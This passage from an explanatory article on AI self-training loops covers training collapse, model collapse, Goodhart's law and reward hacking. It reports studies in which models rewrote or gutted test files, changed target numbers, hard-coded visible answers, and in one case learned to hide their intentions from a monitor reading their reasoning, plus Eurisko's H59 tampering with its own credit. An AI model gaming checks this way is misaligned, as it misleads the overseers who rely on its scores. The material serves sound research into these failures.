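where J is the true average score of model f's answers, and filtering means keeping or reweighting the answers according to the model's own verdicts. A gap of zero means that the model's verdicts don't help to separate its good answers from its bad ones.

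A round of training also needs varied answers, because if the model always writes the same answer, there is nothing to select. The trained model must then reproduce the filtered answers faithfully, which Song and colleagues say it usually does.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. It accepts all its right answers, recognises half of its wrong answers as wrong, and always accepts the other half. Out of every 100 answers, filtering keeps 70, of which 40 are right. Filtering therefore raises accuracy from 40% to 57%, a gap of 17 points. If training reproduces that mix exactly, the new model is right 57% of the time and accepts everything it writes. The gap is now zero, although 43% of its answers are wrong.

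In real models, Song and colleagues found that the gap falls to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the model's ability, and that the effective diversity of the answers falls too. Some small models, including Llama-2 7B, started with no positive gap under nearly all of the checking methods. For larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with the computing power used in their original training, at least under some checking methods. Combining several methods also helped, which makes sense if each one misses different errors.

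### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If training mostly sharpens, a trained model should be better at answering on the first attempt but unable to solve anything new. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with checkable answers has this effect. In their comparison, trained models beat the base models they started from on pass@1, but the base models solved more problems when each model had a large number of attempts.

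Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose the base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to about 48%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61% because the model now seldom solves the second problem, even with 256 attempts. A milder trade-off appears in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, where the larger model with the best single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 had a pass@64 of 92.6%, while two others reached 94.0% and 94.8%.

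ProRL, a 2025 study by researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after training a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The researchers penalised KL divergence from a reference policy and periodically reset that reference to a more recent version of the model. They reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

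These results can both be true, since Yue and colleagues studied existing training methods and ProRL changed the method. Cui and colleagues take a middle position. Their fitted curve supports a ceiling only if entropy runs out, and they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model's success over a very large number of attempts can therefore overstate what it can do. The measure can also understate it. If a base model fails all of 1,000 attempts, its true success rate could still be one in 10,000, and the training may only have made a rare solution common.

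The distinction matters less than it seems to someone running a loop. A loop that draws 32 samples per problem will almost never find a solution that the model writes once in a million attempts, so training that makes the solution common extends what the loop can do. The useful lesson from Yue and colleagues is that gains in pass@1 can hide a loss of the variety that later rounds need.

### When the correct metric falls

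*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) details the collapse mentioned earlier, in which a model trained on code with a pass-or-fail reward lost both the reward and the ability. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, trained with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, though the kind of problems and the reward function stayed the same.

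That run used a single random seed (the starting value for its random choices), so it shows only that such a collapse can happen. Lin's main experiments trained models in ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps each, usually with five seeds. On average, the 7B model's pass@1 peaked at 34% during a campaign and ended at 17%. No campaign lost more than 50 points. On average, 78% of the loss in a campaign came in a single step, which leaves little time to react.

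Lin compared several remedies. One was early stopping, which ended each campaign three steps after the step at which the previous campaign had peaked and passed on the model from that peak. Another replaced REINFORCE with GRPO as the update rule.

| Training of the 7B model | Final pass@1 | 95% confidence interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
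| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each scored well above plain REINFORCE on average, although with so few seeds the intervals overlap. With GRPO, the drops within campaigns still averaged about 17 points, but the models carried more of each campaign's gains into the next one. Combining early stopping with GRPO helped slightly on two seeds, but on the third, pass@1 fell from a peak of 35% to zero in the last campaign. With the 3B model, plain GRPO reached only 6.8%, compared with 4.9% for REINFORCE. In separate runs with longer campaigns, models trained with a KL penalty scored lower than the model trained without one at the end of every campaign after the first.

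How much the training lowered scores, and perhaps whether it lowered them at all, depends on the test. All four results in the table are below the 25% that the untrained 7B model scored, so the training seems to have done harm. But in another of Lin's tests, models trained with five campaigns of plain REINFORCE averaged 12.3% on one set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. On the second set they beat a much larger untrained model, which scored 34.2%.

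Individual readings are also noisy. Lin restarted training for 20 steps from the peak of the 200-step run and from its collapsed state. The restarted runs ended at 81% and 0%, respectively, but their average pass@1 over those steps was similar, at 27% and 24%.

Lin attributes the collapse to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns and losing its general ability to write code. This is plausible, but Lin did not track diversity during training. In the failed Clip-Cov run, the model ended up getting almost everything wrong, and a policy can get stuck there even if its outputs are still varied. If every attempt earns 0, basic REINFORCE makes no update, so the model doesn't recover. Lin's collapsed models may have got stuck in the same way.

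In 2024, Wu, Li and Liu described a less visible decline that they called self-improvement reversal. According to Lin's summary, repeated rounds of fine-tuning and preference training raised pass@1, but the models' answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The gains came mostly from easier problems. Pass@1 was accurate for what it measured, and the losses showed up only in tests of other abilities or of variety. Variety also falls when a majority vote supplies the reward, and a model can end up giving the same answer to every prompt. It also falls in self-play, where the model that writes the questions can start repeating patterns.

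### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline of models that train, generation after generation, on text written by earlier models. Rare kinds of text typically disappear first. Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. Model collapse differs from the cases above because the standard version has no evaluator to select the better outputs.

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested self-training on OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. When the models generated text without a prompt, the 7B model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. Prompting with the first few words of real documents changed little.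 Keeping only text to which the model assigned high probability, or only text to which it assigned low probability, didn't produce a gain either.

These declines are small, and the paper gives no error bars, but they appeared in every setting by the third round. A control run suggests that the generated text caused the declines. Training the 7B model for one round on a billion tokens of real text, with the same settings, raised its average to 60.6.

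The researchers suspected a loss of variety but did not find one. They measured how similar the generated texts were to one another and found no consistent relation to performance. However, their measure averages over all pairs of texts, so it could easily miss the disappearance of rare ones. Quality did fall, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o. When GPT-4o compared the 7B model's unprompted text with real training text, it preferred the model's text 10.8% of the time after one round and 1.4% after three.

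Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably comes from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". This fits what an answer key does in a loop like STaR. But they didn't run a loop with an answer key, or one in which the model judges whether its answers are correct, so their experiments can't show how much of the gain each part contributes.

In 2026, Hector Zenil gave a more general argument, a proof that self-training must degenerate if the share of data from outside the system falls towards zero and each model learns from a finite sample. For example, suppose a model exactly reproduces the mix of topics in its 100 training texts, then writes 100 new texts on which the next model trains. If variety is the chance that two texts drawn at random have different topics, chance alone reduces it by an average of 1% per round, because some topics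 happen to come up less often. After 100 rounds 37% of the variety is left, and after 500 rounds less than 1%. Population geneticists use the same calculation for small populations, which can lose genes by chance.

If each text in the new training set has a 10% chance of coming from the original source, variety settles at about 95% of its original level instead of dying out. If that chance gradually falls to zero while the training set stays at 100 texts, variety disappears again, which is consistent with Zenil's result.

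Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that, in practice, people add generated text to their data without throwing the old data away. They found that models trained this way did not collapse. In the calculation, adding 100 new texts per round and keeping all the earlier ones limits the total further loss to less than 1%, however many rounds follow. The share of real text still falls towards zero, so that decline is not enough to cause collapse on its own. The loss stays small because each new batch makes up less of the collection and so does less damage.

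The calculation has no evaluator, so we can infer little from it about a loop that selects its outputs. The grades bring outside information into such a loop, even if the model wrote all of its training text. The loop can also lose variety much faster than it would by chance. In the three-answer example, one exact step, which has no sampling error, removed about 5% of the entropy.

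## Metric exploitation and why a stalled loop drifts towards it

The stalls and collapses described so far can happen even with an error-free metric. But most metrics have errors, and a loop that has run short of real improvements can keep raising its score by exploiting those errors. There is a simple argument for expecting stalled loops to drift towards metric exploitation, and experiments from 2026 let us check each of its premises.

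### Exploitation, honest error, overfitting and tampering

A wrong output can score well without any exploitation, as the baker's fourth solution did. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which the two are easy to separate. The model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each of several given numbers once. It receives two files, one that states the problem with a blank for the answer and one that contains the test, and it may edit both. An attempt counts as hacking when

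metric = 1 and goal = 0

so the test passes although the answer doesn't solve the original problem. The original test is exact, so this can only happen if the model has altered a file.

Telling exploitation from honest error takes more judgement in ordinary coding tasks. In one example from Khalifa and colleagues, a model made an honest error when it wrote a general sorting routine but omitted a boundary case that the visible tests didn't cover. In another, a model had to write a function on lists of numbers, and the visible tests expected 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9. The model exploited the tests by writing a function that returned those two values for those two lists and 0 for everything else. Both programs pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones, so the researchers used a language model to tell such cases apart. Its labels matched human labels fairly well but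 far from perfectly.

Overfitting means fitting the particular examples the metric uses, as the greedy gate described earlier did. Fresh examples expose overfitting, but they don't expose a rewritten test file, which gives a pass on every new problem too. The boundary between overfitting and metric exploitation isn't sharp, since fresh tests would also expose the function with two memorised answers.

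Tampering is exploitation that changes the evaluator or its inputs. A heuristic in Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s, tampered with its score by taking credit for other heuristics' work. A simulated racing boat that circled for points instead of finishing was not tampering, because it broke no rule of its game. In Countdown-Code, one trained model rewrote the test so that it always passed. Another changed the target instead, from 57 to 175, a number it could reach. File permissions can block both edits, but they would not have stopped the boat from circling.

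None of these definitions requires an intention to cheat. The update treats an honest error and a memorised answer alike if they earn the same reward. A lucky mistake can therefore become exploitation by the whole loop once selection makes it common.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants, which differ in how much harm they do.

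In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus chance error, so the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. Measured in units of that standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is on average 3.5 above the mean on the metric but only 1.8 above the mean on the goal. Selecting by the goal itself would raise the 1.8 to 2.5. Selecting by the metric still improves the goal, and selecting from more candidates improves it more.

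The other variants can be more harmful. In the extremal variant, a relation that holds among ordinary candidates breaks down among extreme ones, as when longer answers are better up to a page and worse beyond it. In the causal variant, the metric and the goal rise together only because something else drives both. For instance, careful legal work tends to produce citations, but adding citations doesn't make the work careful. The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own aims, such as a pupil who studies only what the exam covers.

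Answers can show more signs of quality while getting worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew 86 words longer during training, while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points.

But a metric can be inaccurate without being exploitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a metric that scores every output too high by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour some outputs over others. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues called a metric unhackable if raising it can never lower the goal. They showed that, apart from trivial cases, such a metric must rank all policies exactly as the goal does. Almost no practical metric meets that standard, but the result doesn't show whether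 a given loop will ever reach the policies that the metric and the goal rank differently.

### The over-optimisation curve

In 2023, Leo Gao (not the Gao who tested the gates above), John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how performance on the intended goal changes as optimisation of a flawed metric continues. They couldn't get human judgements of every answer, so they used a large, fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising.

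They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. When they optimised by sampling n answers and keeping the best-scoring one, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. KL is d squared, so the whole gain has gone by the time the policy reaches four times the KL at which it did best.

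Later work has qualified this picture in several ways. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO and similar methods show the same rise and fall, even without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data behind the metric. In their theory the best attainable gain grows roughly as

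√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The safe K therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises the square root of log M by just 40%.

Their measurements fit this formula well, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, but for their smallest reward model a formula with log M in place of its square root fits almost equally well. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they leave policy training and real human preferences to future work.

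The limit on K is measured from the policy that supplied the preference data. A loop that resets its reference policy every round can keep K small in each round and still move far beyond what the data support over many rounds.

The shape of the curve also varies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) identifies four possible courses for the goal: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The kind of metric matters as well. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a preference reward model. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. They note that rewards based on verifiable answers sustain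 much longer optimisation.

### Three places to get stuck

A loop can get stuck because of its search, its metric or both. Suppose seven versions of a system are arranged in a row, and the loop can move one place left or right if the move raises the metric.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Metric | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

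The loop stops at versions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Version 3 is the best for the goal. Version 1 is a local optimum of the goal, and the metric is accurate there. Version 7 scores highest on the metric but is the worst for the goal, like a model that gives every question the same answer because its reward comes from a majority vote. Version 5 is a local optimum of the metric but poor for the goal, so a loop that stops there is stuck with an exploit that scores lower on the metric than version 7.

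Letting the loop move two places at a time helps at version 1, because the loop now reaches version 3. It does harm at version 5, where the loop jumps to version 7 and the goal falls from 2 to 1. With moves of up to four places, the loop jumps to version 7 even from version 3, and the goal falls from 8 to 1.

Correcting the metric to equal the goal lets the loop climb from version 5 through version 4 to version 3. From version 7, the loop moves to version 6 and stops there, at an ordinary local optimum with a goal value of 3. The correction changes nothing for a loop at version 1.

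So fixing a stall can make exploitation worse, and the loop can still be stalled after the exploitation is fixed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports this for language models in gridworlds, which are small test environments laid out on a grid. It concludes that better exploration, together with better methods for working out which actions earned a reward, may not be enough to fix failures caused by the metric.

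### The argument from stalling to exploitation

The claim that a stalled loop drifts towards exploitation rests on four premises:

1. Real gains get smaller or harder to find as the system improves.
2. The metric has errors within the loop's reach.
3. The update rewards any rise in the metric, whatever its source.
4. The gate keeps what scored well, and later rounds build on it.

If all four hold, effort moves from real improvements to exploits. The exploits then accumulate and can become more elaborate because each round builds on the exploits that succeeded in earlier rounds.

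For example, suppose a loop can make real gains of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, each half the last. In every round, it can instead use an exploit that adds 1.5 to the metric and subtracts 0.5 from the goal. The loop starts at zero and takes whichever step raises the metric more.

| Round | Real gain available | Step taken | Metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Real | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | Real | 12 | 12 |
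| 3 | 2 | Real | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | Exploit | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 1 | Exploit | 17 | 13 |
| 13 | 1 | Exploit | 29 | 9 |

The loop never makes the next real improvement, because the exploit raises the metric more every time. After round 13 the metric is at 29 and the goal at 9, whereas a loop that took only real gains would have brought the goal to almost 16. The loop doesn't have to stall completely before it drifts. The drift begins once real gains become smaller than the gain from the exploit, even if real improvements are still available.

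When the loop switches depends on the size of the exploit. It picks an exploit that adds only 0.01 to the metric in round 11, and one that adds 10 in round 1, before any slowdown. The example assumes the exploit is always available. If the proposer never produces it, the metric and the goal both level off at 16 and the loop stalls.

### When honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, test the first premise most directly, because they varied how much honest reward was available. They trained two small open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on coding problems with GRPO and let them rewrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompts never suggested doing so.

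On medium and hard problems, both models went through three phases with each of five random seeds. From the first step, many attempts rewrote the tests, but they mostly failed because the new tests contained cases that the model's own solution couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed something. This worked, and it soon dominated training.

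When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama solved fewer of them and still returned to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models began hacking successfully. This is good evidence that models start exploiting the metric sooner when they get little reward from honest solutions, at least for small models with an easy exploit available.

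The arithmetic of GRPO explains part of the effect. GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has eight attempts, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. If one attempt passes by an exploit and the seven honest ones fail, the exploit's advantage is 2.6. If four of the honest attempts also pass, it drops to 0.8. If all eight pass, it is zero, so that group doesn't reinforce the exploit. The calculation uses only the rewards, so it can't distinguish an honest pass from a false one, which is how the third premise works in practice.

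A ceiling on honest performance therefore isn't enough to produce drift in that setting. It can be enough when an exploit adds reward on top of honest work, as in the experiments in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by the model-training company Prime Intellect. A one-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas", and the training reward included a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The researchers varied how they scored the visible rules and recorded when half of the outputs contained the word.

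| Visible reward during training | Steps until half of outputs had "silver" |
|---|---|
| Stuck near 0, because every rule had to be met | 38 |
| Already at its maximum, with only the easiest rule active | 47 |
| Already at its maximum, with any one rule enough | 51 |
| Rising from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Rising from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The bonus took over fastest where the model could make no progress on the visible task, because the task was either too hard or already done. But it took over in all five settings, including those where the model could still make real gains. The post gives only one figure for each setting, so differences of a few steps may mean nothing. The bonus was also planted deliberately and unrelated to the task, which makes it a cleaner exploit than most.

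### Which errors are within reach

Many loops stall without exploiting anything, as the loop in *Veritas* and those with the strictest statistical gate did. In Khalifa and colleagues' tests, only two of eight models learned to hack Countdown-Code through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the actual arithmetic, although the test remained exploitable throughout. This is the best objection to treating the drift as inevitable. The second premise requires an error that the loop can find, and those six models in effect had none.

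How often a model exploits a flawed metric can depend on its ability. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models of several sizes against the same flawed coding tests. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended up hacking the tests in 8% of attempts, compared with 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Since a self-training loop is meant to produce more capable models, a metric that is safe for one version may not be safe for its successors.

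How often the model already produces an exploit also affects how quickly training amplifies it. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. When that word was "forgotten", its share of stories rose from 7.8% before training to half after 11 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by the end of training, at step 100. The post concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe.

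A self-training loop that loses variety becomes less likely to find new exploits as well as new solutions, because a sufficiently rare hack, like a rare good answer, may never turn up before the run ends. Narrowing can therefore protect a stalled loop from exploiting its metric, but only until something brings an exploit into its outputs.

A sound metric would remove the second premise, and with it the conclusion. Checking answers to maths problems comes close, and Khalifa and colleagues say that it leaves no loophole to exploit, though they mean only the answers. If the goal includes sound reasoning or well-calibrated confidence, checking answers is a flawed metric, as the early STaR experiments and *EpiCaR* showed. Lin's runs showed that even a sound metric doesn't prevent stalls or collapse.

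Better checking reduces metric exploitation on open-ended tasks but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers medical and scientific tasks in which a language model marks answers against a list of criteria. After training with a weak marker, much of the gain in score disappeared when stronger models marked the answers, and exploitation grew as training went on. Stronger markers reduced exploitation substantially, but they couldn't compensate for criteria missing from the list. Judges using the list preferred the trained model even where the list omitted important failures.

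Metric errors that a loop can reach are evidently common in practice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves.

### What passes the gate

Countdown-Code is also a strong test of the fourth premise. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. The model occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, for instance by making the test always pass. They then kept every solution that passed the test, which is a common gate. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

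They fine-tuned on this data the models that hadn't learned to hack, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Several now learned to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate rose from near zero to 96% of the problems in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning and changed nothing else, its hacking stayed near zero throughout, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly. So the model learned to hack because of the few cheats that passed the gate, not because of fine-tuning itself.

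Qwen2.5-7B even copied the method of cheating it had trained on, almost always rewriting the test. A smaller Qwen model that discovered hacking by itself changed the target number instead. Qwen2.5-7B also cheated on coding problems from a different benchmark, by memorising the visible answers, so later training can build on something broader than one trick. On those problems, the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% over the two stages of training.

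The same fine-tuning had less effect on some models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time. But Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% when the researchers used a smaller data set and raised the share of cheats to between 5% and 20%.

The cheats in the first stage of this experiment came from a different model, so that stage is not a self-training loop. A loop would have to produce its first successful cheat itself, and six of the eight models never learned to. The experiment shows how much cheating a gate can let through once cheats exist.

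There is less evidence that exploits become more elaborate. In Wu and Tang's runs, the exploit that finally worked was simpler than the one that failed. The best support comes from a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues. The model they trained began with open hacks such as rewriting the grading script, then learned to hide its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. That is more sophisticated cheating, but it developed in response to the monitor, so a stall is not needed to explain it.

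### Which comes first

Exploitation can also come first and cause the stall. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests at step 0, before there was any progress to slow down. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* scored 50%, 44% and 33% on held-out questions at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, while its training score rose. The test had only 84 questions, but the score had fallen much further by the end of training. In Countdown-Code, two models began hacking as their honest performance levelled off, and two others as it dropped. A model that stops practising honest solutions can lose the ability to produce them, so the exploit may cause the halt in real progress.

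Beigi and colleagues followed the sequence in more detail by training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on an incomplete set of tests with three known holes. One hole let the program return an object that counted as equal to anything. They measured the goal with a complete set of tests that never affected training. They called a solution a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

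At each stage, the researchers also showed the model the same tasks and candidate solutions and asked whether the solution was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass such a test while failing the task. Two other language models graded the replies. The researchers call the ability to answer all three questions PRIME, after the initials of the paper's title.

| Training step | Event |
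|---|---|
| About 27 | The model starts to judge correctness well |
| About 47 | It starts to predict what the flawed tests accept |
| About 100 | The true pass rate peaks at 49% |
| About 103 | It starts to explain how an exploit would work |
| About 164 | Hacks reach a sustained 25% of attempts |
| End of training | 86% pass rate on the flawed tests, 12% on the complete ones |

The order of events fits the argument, since the ability to explain exploits appeared just as real progress stopped, and sustained hacking followed about 60 steps later. But the true pass rate was already falling during those 60 steps, as solutions that passed the flawed tests but only partly satisfied the complete ones became more common. The drift therefore began with overfitting to the test suite, and outright hacks took over later. The run doesn't show that the end of real progress caused the hacking, because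 the researchers didn't vary how much real improvement was available, as Wu and Tang did.

It's also unclear how much of PRIME is specific to cheating, because the first component is something any good programmer needs and the third question nearly prompts the model to look for a loophole. The combined score is still useful as a warning. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts, those with a high PRIME score were hacking in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, compared with only 25% for checkpoints that had already hacked in 15–30% of attempts but had a low score.

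At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched copies of the model to different rewards. When they closed two of the three holes, hacking shifted to the third. When they rewarded true performance instead, hacking fell from 40% of attempts to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the PRIME score hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, when it had taken 164 the first time. A developer who repairs a metric and later reintroduces the same hole can expect much less warning than before.

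## Cases from Eurisko, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

Researchers cannot read a trained language model line by line, so in the experiments described so far they had to use scores and outputs to infer what training had changed. Older and smaller systems are easier to inspect. Their designers could find the error that the loop was exploiting by reading the rule that had earned a suspicious score or by watching the simulated creature. They seldom recorded whether progress had stalled before the loop began exploiting the error.

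### How Eurisko rated its own rules

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, was an early attempt to make a program improve its own methods. Its predecessor, AM, explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, but could not learn new ones. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how Lenat stored each heuristic in the same format as a mathematical concept or a ship's weapon, so that heuristics could examine and rewrite one another.

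Each entry had a rating called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which changed with experience. In a war game, for example, the energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make the gun useless. Other things being equal, the program preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, so Worth served as the metric for its goal of making useful discoveries.

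One rewrite shows the loop working as intended. Eurisko replaced an AND with an OR in the test for whether a successful heuristic, H12, might apply. The new version passed this test much more often but was relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It followed each rule only with some probability, tracked how well the rules did, and eventually kept one that forbade replacing AND with OR in such tests.

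Another heuristic, H59, was one of the first that Eurisko wrote, and its Worth soon reached 999. Lenat couldn't at first see why it rated so highly, but then found that whenever the program recorded a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was metric exploitation by tampering, since H59 changed the records that determined its rating. The program was still at an early stage, so the exploitation didn't depend on a stall.

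Ordinary safeguards couldn't solve the problem, because the heuristics could rewrite any of Eurisko's code, including the safeguards. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

The story rests on Lenat's own account. He calls H59 an example of a generic problem but names no other heuristic that took credit in this way. He also doesn't report whether the program made fewer discoveries while H59 was active, so we know that H59 didn't deserve its rating but not how much harm it did.

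He also describes a heuristic that recommended eliminating every heuristic the program had written. Eurisko happened to apply this rule to the rule itself early on, and so eliminated it. If Eurisko had applied it to other heuristics first, it might have removed much of what the program had learned.

### A winning fleet made of loopholes

Lenat also used Eurisko to design fleets for a tournament of Traveller, a game in which each player spends a trillion credits on imaginary warships. The program began with a sensible fleet of 20 large ships, simulated battles between variants, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. It used these rules to design the next variants, so gains compounded. After about 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The fleet won the national tournament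 in 1981, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different design after the organisers changed the game's rules.

Many of the fleet's advantages came from flaws in the game. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could still fight at full strength.

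Whether this counts as metric exploitation depends on the goal. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the simulated battles were a good measure of that, so the run was a case of compounding improvement. If he had wanted to learn how to design real warships, the same fleet would have been an exploit, because few of its lessons applied outside the game, as he acknowledges.

The program also had a way to escape dead ends. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko treated the cycle as a kind of local maximum. It kept all three designs at a reduced Worth and tried a very different fleet next.

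Lenat intervened in the loop roughly every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He later told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played Traveller by hand, but his pruning still makes the tournament weak evidence of what Eurisko could have done unaided.

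### Why Eurisko ran out of progress

Eurisko ran out of things to try in Traveller. Its task list shrank over several days until the program merged it back into the list for games in general. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. It found some useful heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests that mathematicians might already have found most of what simple methods could find there, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly.

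He explains more fully why AM stalled. AM made new concepts by changing small pieces of Lisp code. Basic mathematical ideas have very short definitions in Lisp, so a random change often produced another meaningful idea. As AM built on its discoveries, definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes produced fewer useful results. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* adds that AM couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, which might have guided the changes better.

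Heuristics were even harder to modify, because some contained more than a page of code. Lenat broke them into smaller parts with specific purposes, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common again. Shorter pieces may have helped so much because a change had fewer lines to conflict with. If, for example, each line had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with a change, the change would avoid any conflict 86% of the time in a 3-line piece but only 5% of the time in a 60-line piece.

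Better versions may have existed, but the proposer hardly ever produced them. The loop stalled because of how it represented its candidates, and a more accurate Worth would not have helped.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) describes his attempt to rebuild these programs and identifies a related cause. Progress continues only if a program can use its new concepts to make further discoveries. One of AM's heuristics detected when lists had the same length and replaced each list with a row of identical marks, which Lenat named "Numbers". This opened up arithmetic, but the heuristic had nothing to work on in the rows of marks, so AM used it only once.

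It is less clear how far these explanations apply to Eurisko. An article on LessWrong, a discussion site, attributes Eurisko's stalling to the need to enter concepts by hand for each new subject. Lenat did add 146 concepts for Traveller, but this need better explains why Eurisko was slow to move to new subjects than why it stalled within one. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had run follow-up studies to establish why AM succeeded and failed. Such studies may now be possible for Eurisko. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a web page about files recovered from a Stanford archive, one enthusiast has run Eurisko again with almost no changes.

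### Exploits in digital evolution

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies those that score best, and makes random changes to the copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects first-hand accounts of what such searches have produced. The contributors checked the facts but chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often exploits occur.

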